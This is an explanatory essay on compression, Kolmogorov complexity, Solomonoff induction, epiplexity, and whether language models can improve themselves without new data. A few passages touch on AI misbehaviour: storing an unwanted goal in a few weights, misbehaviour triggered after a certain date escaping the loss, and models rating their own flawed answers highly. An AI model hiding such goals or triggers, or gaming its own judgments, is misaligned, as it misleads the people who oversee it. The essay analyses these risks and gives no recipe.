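Vergara-Browne and colleagues took the pretrained model as given and counted the bits that post-training has to add to it. Pretraining can also be measured in bits. It lowers a language model's loss, here the average surprisal of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss also determines how small a file the model could compress the text into, so some researchers conclude that learning, or even intelligence, is a form of compression.

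### Training loss as file length

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text into a file. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, and makes each segment as wide as that token's probability. The sender keeps the segment for the actual first token, divides it in the same way for the second token, and so on. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the last segment is 1/64 wide. Specifying a point inside it takes about 6 binary digits, the sum of the three surprisals (1 + 2 + 3). A receiver with the same model makes the same divisions and recovers the tokens by finding which segments contain the point.

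*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) limits the overhead to at most 2 bits for a whole text, however long. The compressed file is therefore almost exactly as long as the model's total loss on the text.

This length is a Shannon quantity, the surprisal of the text under the model's probabilities. Its average over texts from some source is the entropy of the source plus the KL divergence, a penalty for differences between the model's probabilities and the source's. An upper bound on K must also include the length of a program for the model, since the receiver needs it to decode the text.

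### What the weights cost

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 83 MB, or 8.3% of its original size. Gzip compresses the same text to 323 MB. But at 16 bits each, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 GB, so the weights and compressed text together are about 140 times the size of the original file. If both programs kept up the same rates on more text, Chinchilla's total would become smaller than gzip's only after about 580 GB of text. Chinchilla may also compress unfamiliar text less well, since its training data included Wikipedia.

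The sender can avoid transmitting the weights by using prequential coding, in which the receiver repeats the training. *NNCP v2* (Bellard, 2021) describes a program that does this with a network of 187 million weights. The weights would take 374 MB at 16 bits each, yet the program compressed the same gigabyte of Wikipedia to 112 MB. A later version led the ranking in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* as of March 2026.

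| Method | Compressed text | What else the receiver needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 MB | A 0.04 MB program | 322.6 MB |
| Chinchilla | 83 MB | 140,000 MB of weights | 140,083 MB |
| NNCP, version 3.2 | 106.6 MB | A 0.6 MB program | 107.3 MB |

NNCP's total, about 858 million bits, is an upper limit on K if the reference machine is a computer with the right graphics card and software. Decompression takes nearly three days, compared with 17 seconds for gzip, but running time does not affect K.

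Repeating the training on the original text is wasteful if the receiver wants only the trained network. Finzi and colleagues use a code that trains a "student" network on text sampled from a "teacher". Any typical sample will do, so the sender can pick one that takes few bits to describe given what the student already predicts. Each step then adds roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's to the code length. Details that neither network can predict add almost nothing, so the code length mostly measures what the student still has to learn.

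### Images, sound and unfamiliar data

Delétang and colleagues also compressed a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech. These are the compressed sizes as percentages of the originals, leaving out the weights:

| Compressor | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
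| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Small network, 200,000 weights | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for sound. Either way, a model trained mainly on text compressed images and sound better than programs designed for them. Its weights stayed fixed, so it must have inferred the patterns from its input, which was at most 2,048 bytes at a time.

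The two small networks, trained only on Wikipedia, made the images and sound larger. The bigger network compressed text much better than the smaller one but did worse on both images and sound. A model that compresses familiar data well may therefore still predict unfamiliar data badly. Chinchilla avoided this failure, but it was larger than these networks and trained on more varied data, so the comparison does not show which difference helped.

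### Compression and benchmark scores

Models that compress text well also tend to do well on tests. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured compression on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the task, for example between compression of ordinary web pages and scores in mathematics.

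In November 2026, Schaeffer and Koyejo's *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* reported far weaker correlations. Its models shared a design and had trained on the same documents in the same order, but used 85 different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. The correlation between bits per byte and test score was −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for a grammar test.

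Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer even when a model has learned nothing. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so a larger vocabulary means more bits per token. It also means fewer tokens per byte. Bits per byte is the product of the two, and for English web text it is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also split the number of bits needed to encode a correct multiple-choice answer into two parts. The first part is for giving any of the listed answers rather than other text, and the second is for choosing the right one. For an idealised untrained model on the benchmark MMLU, the first part takes 95.5 bits and the second 40.0. Enlarging the vocabulary from about 39,000 tokens to a million adds 27.8 bits, 20 of them to the first part, while accuracy stays at chance. In 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer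 also mostly affected the first part, which the test does not measure.

The two sets of results are compatible. Huang and colleagues' models differed greatly in size and training, which affect both compression and test scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo's models differed much less, and their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated runs, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Bits per character is useful for identifying large differences between pretrained models, but is a poor way to choose between similar ones.

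### How much a model can memorise

A model can compress its training text by learning general patterns or by memorising particular passages. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define the memorisation of a text x in a trained model θ as

K(x) − K(x|θ),

the number of bits that having the model saves. To separate memorisation from general knowledge, they also give both terms access to a reference model that represents the true source of the data. Since K is uncomputable, they replace each term with a surprisal under a model. They acknowledge that they started from probabilities, moved to Kolmogorov complexity and then returned to probabilities.

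Their main experiment used random data, in which there is nothing general to learn. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added examples, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights memorised about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. The models stored an average of about 3.5 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. The researchers give 3.6 as their headline figure. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

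The figure also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method to a different family of models that learned random labels, and found 0.785 bits per weight.

The Kolmogorov definition, taken literally, would give a very different answer. The random strings came from a computer's pseudorandom generator, so a short program with the right seed can print the whole dataset. The dataset's K is therefore small, and no model can have memorised more than K(x) bits of it. The experiment instead measured a saving in surprisal for an observer that cannot find the seed. If the strings had come from coin tosses, the two definitions would almost certainly have agreed closely. For ordinary text, both surprisals are only upper limits on the corresponding values of K, so the difference between them could be too high or too low.

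The measurement still implies a limit on how much a model can store word for word. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 GB of arbitrary data, about 1/2,000 of the size of that text. It cannot have memorised most of the text, though it may have memorised many individual passages. Capacity is much less of an obstacle to storing an unwanted goal, since an instruction of 100 bits would use the capacity of only about 28 weights at the same rate.

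### Is compression intelligence?

According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed in 1999 that the test of AI should be how accurately it predicts the next character in a sentence. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), he argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. A program that could accurately predict how likely people were to give each possible reply could also produce convincing replies. The Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing Wikipedia, is based on the same idea. Mahoney's argument has held up well as a forecast of what text prediction could achieve.

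But people often leave out a condition of the equivalence between prediction and compression. Mazor and colleagues prove that a fast next-token predictor can be turned into a fast compressor with a loss of at most 2 bits, and that a fast compressor can be turned into a fast predictor if it preserves order. A compressor preserves order if, whenever one text comes before another in dictionary order, its compressed version does too. The codes for all texts with a given beginning then form an unbroken range. A binary search finds the two ends of the range, and comparing the sizes of such ranges gives the probability of each next token.

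Without that condition, an excellent compressor may be useless for prediction. Suppose every file consists of a million pseudorandom bits followed by the 256-bit seed that generated them. A compressor can store only the seed and regenerate the rest later. A next-token predictor has to predict the bits before it reaches the seed. If the generator is secure, no fast predictor can do noticeably better than guessing, so encoding the file with its predictions takes about a million bits. Mazor and colleagues prove that such cases exist if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Cryptographers widely believe that they do. If they do not, any fast compressor yields a nearly equivalent predictor.

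Even where the equivalence holds, it connects compression only to prediction. Linking compression to intelligence also requires a definition of intelligence, and Huang and colleagues use average benchmark scores. Compression can improve without what most people would call an increase in intelligence. In *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), a small language model needed 2.877 bits per byte to compress text with every line reversed. Access to a tool that reverses lines reduced this to 0.742. For records of chess games, access to the list of legal moves reduced the bits needed per move from 9.8 to 6.5. The list saves bits by ruling out illegal moves, but it does not help a player decide which legal move is best.

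Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Good predictions help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are. Two agents with opposite goals could use the same predictor, and they would compress text equally well.

### Has a good compressor found the true source?

The source's own probabilities give the lowest possible average loss. A model that reached this minimum would match the source's predictions in every situation the source produces with positive probability. A low loss does not necessarily mean that a model has discovered how the data arose.

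Nobody knows the entropy of human text, so nobody knows how far a model's loss is from the minimum. A small average gap can also hide serious errors. Suppose one token in a million comes up in a situation where the right answer is certain, and the model gives that answer a probability of 1/1,000. This adds about 10 bits per million tokens, or 0.00001 bits per token, which would be very hard to notice. Errors in situations that never arise in the data, such as a program's misbehaviour after a certain date, add nothing to the loss.

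A model can also match a source's predictions without containing the same mechanism. The best fast model of a secure pseudorandom generator treats its output as coin tosses. In the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited computing power can apply the rules directly, but one with less may do better by learning which shapes appear and how they move. Finzi and colleagues use this example to argue that a model can learn structure that the generating program does not contain. They hope such structure will be useful in new tasks, but caution that their measure of it is "not a guarantee" that a model will generalise to any particular task.

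### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes Solomonoff's predictor as the ideal form of both prediction and compression, and tries to approximate it with a neural network. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) goes further and claims to prove that ordinary language models already approximate this predictor.

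For each text x, Wan and Mei construct programs that consist of the text's arithmetic code, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for continuing the text. The model's weights are not part of the programs, because the reference machine has them built in. Let A(x) be the total weight of these programs. Since they are only some of the programs that print x on this machine,

A(x) ≤ M(x),

where M is the machine's universal prior. This much is proved, but the same construction works for any computable predictor, including one that treats all letters as equally likely.

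Wan and Mei add that A(x) approaches M(x) as the loss falls. A lower loss on x shortens the arithmetic code and so raises A(x), but they give no bound on the remaining gap. For a million digits from a secure pseudorandom generator, M(x) is at least 2 to the power of minus a few thousand if the generator has a short program. But a fast predictor will nearly always give the digits a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000), however long it is trained.

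Their second theorem concerns next-token prediction. They show that the prediction based on A is approximately the language model's own, as expected, because they built A from that model. They then assume that the prediction based on A is close to the one based on M. The inequality does not justify this assumption. If A is too small by a factor of 2 before a token and by a factor of 200 after it, the predicted probability of that token is too small by a factor of 100.

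Building the weights into the reference machine also leaves most of the program length uncounted. On an ordinary machine, the programs for a model the size of Chinchilla would be up to 1.12 trillion bits longer. If the reference machine can contain that many bits, the result is open to Sterkenburg's objection that every computable predictor approximates some universal prior.

Wan and Mei's theory also leads them to recommend filling a prompt with examples that the model finds difficult. In their tests on three classification tasks, this always beat choosing the examples on which the model was most confident. The gain reached 13 percentage points for one small model on spam detection, but was only 0.3 for a larger one. The advice may be useful, but its success is weak evidence for the theory, because many accounts of learning predict that difficult examples are more informative than easy ones.

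Even if a model approximated Solomonoff induction, that would not settle how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. The convergence bound weights each error by how likely the true source is to produce that situation, so it allows large errors in situations the source rarely produces. The bound also covers only predictions, and accurate predictions do not determine a goal. For example, a model of human text has to predict both what liars write and what honest people write. Post-training then changes the predictor, and Huang and colleagues left post-trained models out of their main comparison because such models are no longer general-purpose compressors.

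## Whether computation can create information

AI systems have taught themselves superhuman chess and solved open mathematical problems without any new observations. Some researchers nevertheless conclude that AI systems cannot improve themselves for long without fresh data from the world. They reason that a language model trained on its own output is learning from text it could already have produced, so it seems to have nothing to gain. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's definitions of information cannot explain the successes in chess and mathematics, because under both definitions a computer gains almost no information by working out the consequences of what it already has.

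### A ceiling on self-improvement

Zenil (2026) formalizes the case for a ceiling in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*. A later version of the paper describes language models as Shannon compressors rather than Solomonoff estimators. Let P be the distribution of authentic text and Q the distribution of a model's text. In each round, a share α of the next model's training text is authentic and the rest comes from the current model. Self-improvement without outside help means that α shrinks to zero.

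Zenil's main theorem covers the case where α is zero and each model fits a finite sample of N texts from the previous one. On average, entropy then falls every round:

average of H(Qₜ₊₁) ≤ H(Qₜ) − Δ(N),

where Δ(N) is a positive loss due to sampling. A finite sample misses some rare texts, and a model that copies the sample gives them zero probability, so they never return. The loss cannot stay constant, since the entropy of a distribution over texts cannot fall below zero, but the direction is right for a model that copies its sample.

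How fast this happens depends on the sample size. Diversity here means the chance that two random outputs differ. If each model exactly copies the frequencies in a sample of N texts, diversity falls on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N per round. It halves after about 693 rounds with 1,000 texts per round, and after about 693,000 rounds with a million. If the sample starts at 1,000 texts and doubles every round, about 99.8% of the diversity is never lost.

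A second theorem concerns drift. Suppose each round adds a random error of typical size σ to an average feature of the texts, such as how often they mention Paris. With no authentic data, the errors accumulate as a random walk and reach about 100σ after 10,000 rounds. If 1% of the data in every round were authentic, the error would stay around 7σ.

Zenil also applies the data-processing inequality. The new model depends on P only through the old one, so its mutual information with P cannot exceed the old model's. Zenil infers that "intelligence" cannot grow in a closed loop.

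That inference is too strong. Low entropy is compatible with great ability, since a chess player who always finds the best move has zero entropy in their choice of move in every position. Mutual information requires uncertainty about the source. If the rules of chess are fixed and known, their mutual information with a player's moves is zero for a beginner and a world champion alike. The entropy theorem also assumes that nobody filters the samples, but practical methods often discard the bad ones.

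Zenil makes an exception for systems with a perfect verifier, such as a game engine. Zenil argues that open-ended work has no such verifier, that a learned verifier would decay along with the model, and that the model could exploit a crude fixed test. The exception is broad, however, because it includes formal mathematics, where a proof checker is a reliable verifier.

### Searching for programs instead

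Zenil's remedy is to search for short programs that generate the data. One method runs many small Turing machines and counts how often each output appears, which approximates algorithmic probability for short strings. Another cuts longer objects into blocks and combines the estimates for each block. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, a program that prints even numbers also predicts 10 and 12, which a table of observed frequencies cannot do.

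The January version is wrong to claim that this escapes the data-processing inequality because the universal prior supplies outside information. The prior is the same whichever program generated the data, so it carries no information about which one did. It can only help a learner make better use of the data. The later version accepts that such methods obey the conservation of information and says that extra computing makes more hypotheses available.

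An experiment in the later version used 48 sequences from a list of 11,250 simple mechanisms. Each predictor was given 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right. Searching the list and weighting the compatible mechanisms by algorithmic probability got 65%, but weighting them equally got 75%. The list therefore helped more than the preference for short programs. Because the right answers came from the list, it also gave the search methods prior knowledge that the network lacked.

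In a second test, a system scored 54% after 14 rounds of learning from its own predictions. It scored 99% when each round also included one true bit from a random position, and 100% when the system chose the position. This shows the value of outside data in a task where only outside data could distinguish the candidates.

Zenil also tested whether language models predict as a Solomonoff-style mixture would. A mixture that gives some predictor a weight of 10% can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it. On sequences of 24 symbols drawn from three digits, all 26 models fell more than 3.32 bits behind a predictor that just counts symbols. The median model was 36.5 bits behind on its worst sequence, and the best was 4.5 bits behind. The 10% is arbitrary, since a universal mixture could give the counting predictor much less weight. Tests on longer sequences, of up to 256 symbols,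 are more informative. Of six models, three levelled off at between about 7 and 13 bits behind, and the other three kept falling further behind. For at least some models, this counts against Wan and Mei's claim that ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction. But the test used only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them, which for one model meant discarding up to 83% of the total probability.

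### What unlimited computing already knows

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a proof adds almost no algorithmic information to its theorem. A short program can go through all strings in order, run a proof checker on each, and print the first valid proof of the theorem. Only the theorem changes from case to case, so for every provable theorem

K(proof | theorem) ≤ c,

where the proof is the first one the search finds and c covers the checker and a few instructions. Shannon's measure gives a similar answer, because a theorem that follows from the axioms has probability 1 and a surprisal of zero. Yet if the first proof is 10,000 bits long, the search may have to check around 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings.

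The same holds for mathematics as a whole. Kotha's explainer *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* considers all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. They seem to contain an enormous amount of structure, but a very short program can generate them by trying every string and keeping those that pass.

AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of weights. If the random choices in training come from a generator with a fixed seed, the rules, the training program and the seed determine every weight. The network's entropy is then zero, and its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny compared with the tens of megabytes the network occupies. An observer with unlimited computing power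 wouldn't even need the network, because a short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game.

A more recent case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis said that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026, Anthropic published a faster algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human input.

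The algorithm follows from the definition of the problem, so by the unbounded measures it added almost no information. In a sense, people already had such an algorithm. In 1973 Levin described a search procedure that runs all programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time and checks their output. If a program of l bits finds solutions quickly, Levin's procedure takes at most about 2ˡ times as long, and that factor does not grow with n. The procedure therefore also ran in 2^o(n) time on formulas that have a solution, but nobody knew this, and a factor such as 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ made the procedure useless. The new result added knowledge that people with limited time did not have.

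### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues propose measuring information relative to an observer with a limited amount of computing. They start from three statements that hold under Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories but seem to conflict with experience:

- Deterministic processing cannot create information, yet AlphaZero learned a great deal from short rules.
- The total information in two objects does not depend on their order, yet language models predict English better forwards than backwards.
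- A model trained to predict data can at best match the source, yet it may have to learn things that the source never used.

Their definition is a two-part code, as in MDL, with a time limit. Let X be a random source of data, usually a whole dataset of independent examples. Consider every program P that can both generate samples and calculate the probability of any given string within time T. Choose the program P* that minimises

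length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, and the second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy of X. Epiplexity measures the structure the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. MDL is used to compare models for a given dataset, whereas epiplexity is used to compare datasets for a given amount of computation.

The difference from earlier measures is clearest for pseudorandom data. The table assumes a secure generator and an observer limited to fast programs:

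| Source of a million bits | Shannon entropy | Kolmogorov complexity of an output | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 | Almost always about 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | Very low |
| A generator with a 256-bit seed | At most 256 | At most about 256, plus the generator | About 1,000,000 | Very low |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 | Very low | Very low | Very low |

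Finzi and colleagues prove the middle row for generators in general. If no fast test can distinguish n bits of output from coin tosses with an advantage greater than ε, the time-bounded entropy is between n − 2 − nε and n + c, and the epiplexity is at most c + nε. The proof uses the fact that a model can give at most one string in 2ᵗ a probability of 2^(−(n−t)) or more, so coin tosses rarely produce such a string. If a fast model often gave the generator's output such a high probability, it could be used as a test to distinguish that output from coin tosses.

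A time limit alone would not achieve this. The time-limited complexity Kᵗ that Kolmogorov planned to study is low for every output of a secure generator, because the generator runs quickly and a program for one output can contain its seed. A model of the source, however, has to cover all the seeds and cannot quickly compute which one produced a given string. Time-limited sophistication fails because it is almost zero for every string, since a short program that runs any other program and stops it after a deadline can always serve as the "model".

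Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, reaches a related result. If an efficiently computable model predicts the pseudorandom generator's output at least as well as coin tosses do, and never gives a string an extremely small probability, then its KL divergence from coin tosses is negligible. Training on pseudorandom data therefore pushes an ideal efficient learner towards a truly random model, even though a fixed rule generates the data. Fortnow sees this as a strength of machine learning, since a model can use randomness to represent complexity it cannot untangle.

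Epiplexity works less well for a single fixed object. As in ideal MDL, storing an incompressible n-bit string in the model and treating it as coin tosses give nearly the same total length, so a difference of a few bits between reference machines can determine whether its epiplexity is n or almost zero. Using random datasets avoids this tie but makes epiplexity, like Shannon entropy, a property of a source, so it does not measure how much structure an individual text such as *War and Peace* contains.

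### How much the theorems prove

A generator can turn 256 random bits into a million that look random, so deterministic processing can raise time-bounded entropy by almost a million bits. This resolves the first paradox only for noise. Finzi and colleagues have no comparable theorem showing that processing can create a large amount of learnable structure.

The proof that high epiplexity exists uses functions that look random to anyone without a secret key. Someone who knows the key can predict the function's output exactly, but including the key makes the model longer. There are too few very short programs to predict the outputs well for every key, so at least one key requires a longer model. The guaranteed minimum epiplexity grows only as the logarithm of the data's size. For strings of a million bits, the expression in the proof comes to about 18 bits, assuming a million is large enough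 for the proof to apply. The real epiplexity could be much higher, but the proof guarantees far less than the gigabytes in a large network.

These theorems assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not refute the assumption, because a running time of 2^o(n) can still grow faster than every polynomial. With a running time of 2^√n, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

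For learnable structure, the evidence comes from experiments in which Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours. Each network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the networks learned almost at once, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Rule 30 produced high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the networks made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high. The programs for the three rules are almost the same length and take the same time to run, so neither program length nor running time predicts how much a network can learn from the output.

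### Order and inference

The second paradox concerns the order of the data. Because factoring is much slower than multiplying, a learner with limited computing time can predict two primes followed by their product more easily than the product followed by the primes. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any one-way function that permutes the set of n-bit strings, the total time-bounded entropy with the output before the input exceeds the total with the input first by more than any fixed multiple of log n.

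The researchers tested the effect of order by training some models on chess moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. With little compute, the two orders gave similar results. With more compute, putting the position first led to higher loss and higher epiplexity. The researchers then trained a 10-million-weight model from each group on 50,000 examples of new tasks. The two models did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A higher training loss can therefore accompany more useful learning.

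A detective story illustrates the third paradox. The author can choose the murderer first and invent clues to match, but a reader has to reason from the clues to predict the name. In one experiment, the data came from a random Markov chain with eight symbols. Each example included some of the chain's transition probabilities and hid the rest. The program that produced the data used the probabilities directly, but the networks also learned to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. Their epiplexity was highest when some probabilities were visible and some were hidden, because they then had to use the visible ones and estimate the others.

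More computing can also reduce epiplexity. When networks had to predict rule 54 over 64 steps, those with a small budget learned increasingly elaborate regularities about moving patterns and collisions. Above a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate steps did better because they could apply the short rule repeatedly, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be unusual for natural data, where the underlying short program, if there is one, would take far too much computing to run.

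### What the estimates measure

Nobody can search every program that runs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The quick, prequential method measures the area under the loss curve above its final level. It is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound. The more rigorous method, the student-and-teacher code, produces a description of the network with a known decoding time, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long. The quick estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

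Even the rigorous method does not bound the true epiplexity. It gives the length of one program, but the best program might be shorter, or longer and much better at predicting. The sudden drop for rule 54 shows how much the estimate can change when researchers allow another kind of network.

For natural data, Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and least in small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail such as exact pixel values. They also extrapolated to a trillion tokens using published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and amount of training data. With ample computing power, their formula gives about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) of epiplexity for text and 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wide range of other tasks. But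 there is no natural sense in which a token of text and a pixel are equal amounts of data, and changing how the images were divided into tokens could more than double the figure.

Finzi and colleagues also examined an existing method that selects training data by favouring the parts of a collection where the loss is falling fastest. Compared with ordinary sampling, it gave a model with 1.3 billion weights better average results on seven tasks and a higher estimated epiplexity. A method that seeks out falling losses is likely to increase the area under the loss curve anyway, so this is weak evidence that epiplexity caused the improvement. The chess experiment is better evidence because both orders contained the same games.

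### Synthetic data, self-play and rapid self-improvement

A system can lack information because it has not made an observation, or because it has not worked out what its existing information implies. In the first case, the data-processing inequality means that no processing can supply the missing information, so synthetic text cannot reveal the result of an experiment if the existing data leave it open. The inequality does not prevent progress in the second case, where a system can generate problems, solve them slowly and train itself to solve similar ones quickly.

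Synthetic data is not automatically useful. If a short, fast program can undo a transformation, the transformation adds little to the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend transformations that are hard to reverse. But a transformation can be hard to reverse and still not produce useful data, as with encryption, which turns text into apparent noise.

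A model can learn from its own outputs when a verifier selects the correct ones. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a proof checker identifies the success. Training on that solution could raise its probability from 1/1,000 to nearly 1, which lowers its surprisal by about 10 bits. The model gains those bits from its own attempts and a short checking program, with no outside data. Zenil's entropy theorem does not apply because the checker discards the failures.

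The expected number of attempts doubles with each bit of surprisal. A solution with a surprisal of 60 bits would take about 10¹⁸ attempts, so a system has to approach hard problems through easier ones that it sometimes solves. Self-play can provide a sequence of such problems, because an opponent that improves at the same rate remains beatable without becoming trivial to beat.

The no-new-information argument therefore sets no general limit on rapid self-improvement. A better training algorithm may be deducible, as the 3-SAT algorithm was. However, epiplexity does not show that improvement will be fast. It does not predict how much computing the next discovery will take, and high epiplexity does not mean that what a model learns will make it better at research. Forecasts of speed need evidence about the resources discoveries require and how often proposed improvements must be tested on real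 systems.

Learning what people want depends far more on observation than learning chess or mathematics does. No short program can check an answer about human wishes the way Lean checks a proof, and a model trained on its own judgments may learn to give answers that it wrongly rates highly. Debate between copies of a model could make its answers more consistent, but even a million rounds could not reveal how a particular person would answer a question that the training data leave open, unless somebody asked that person.
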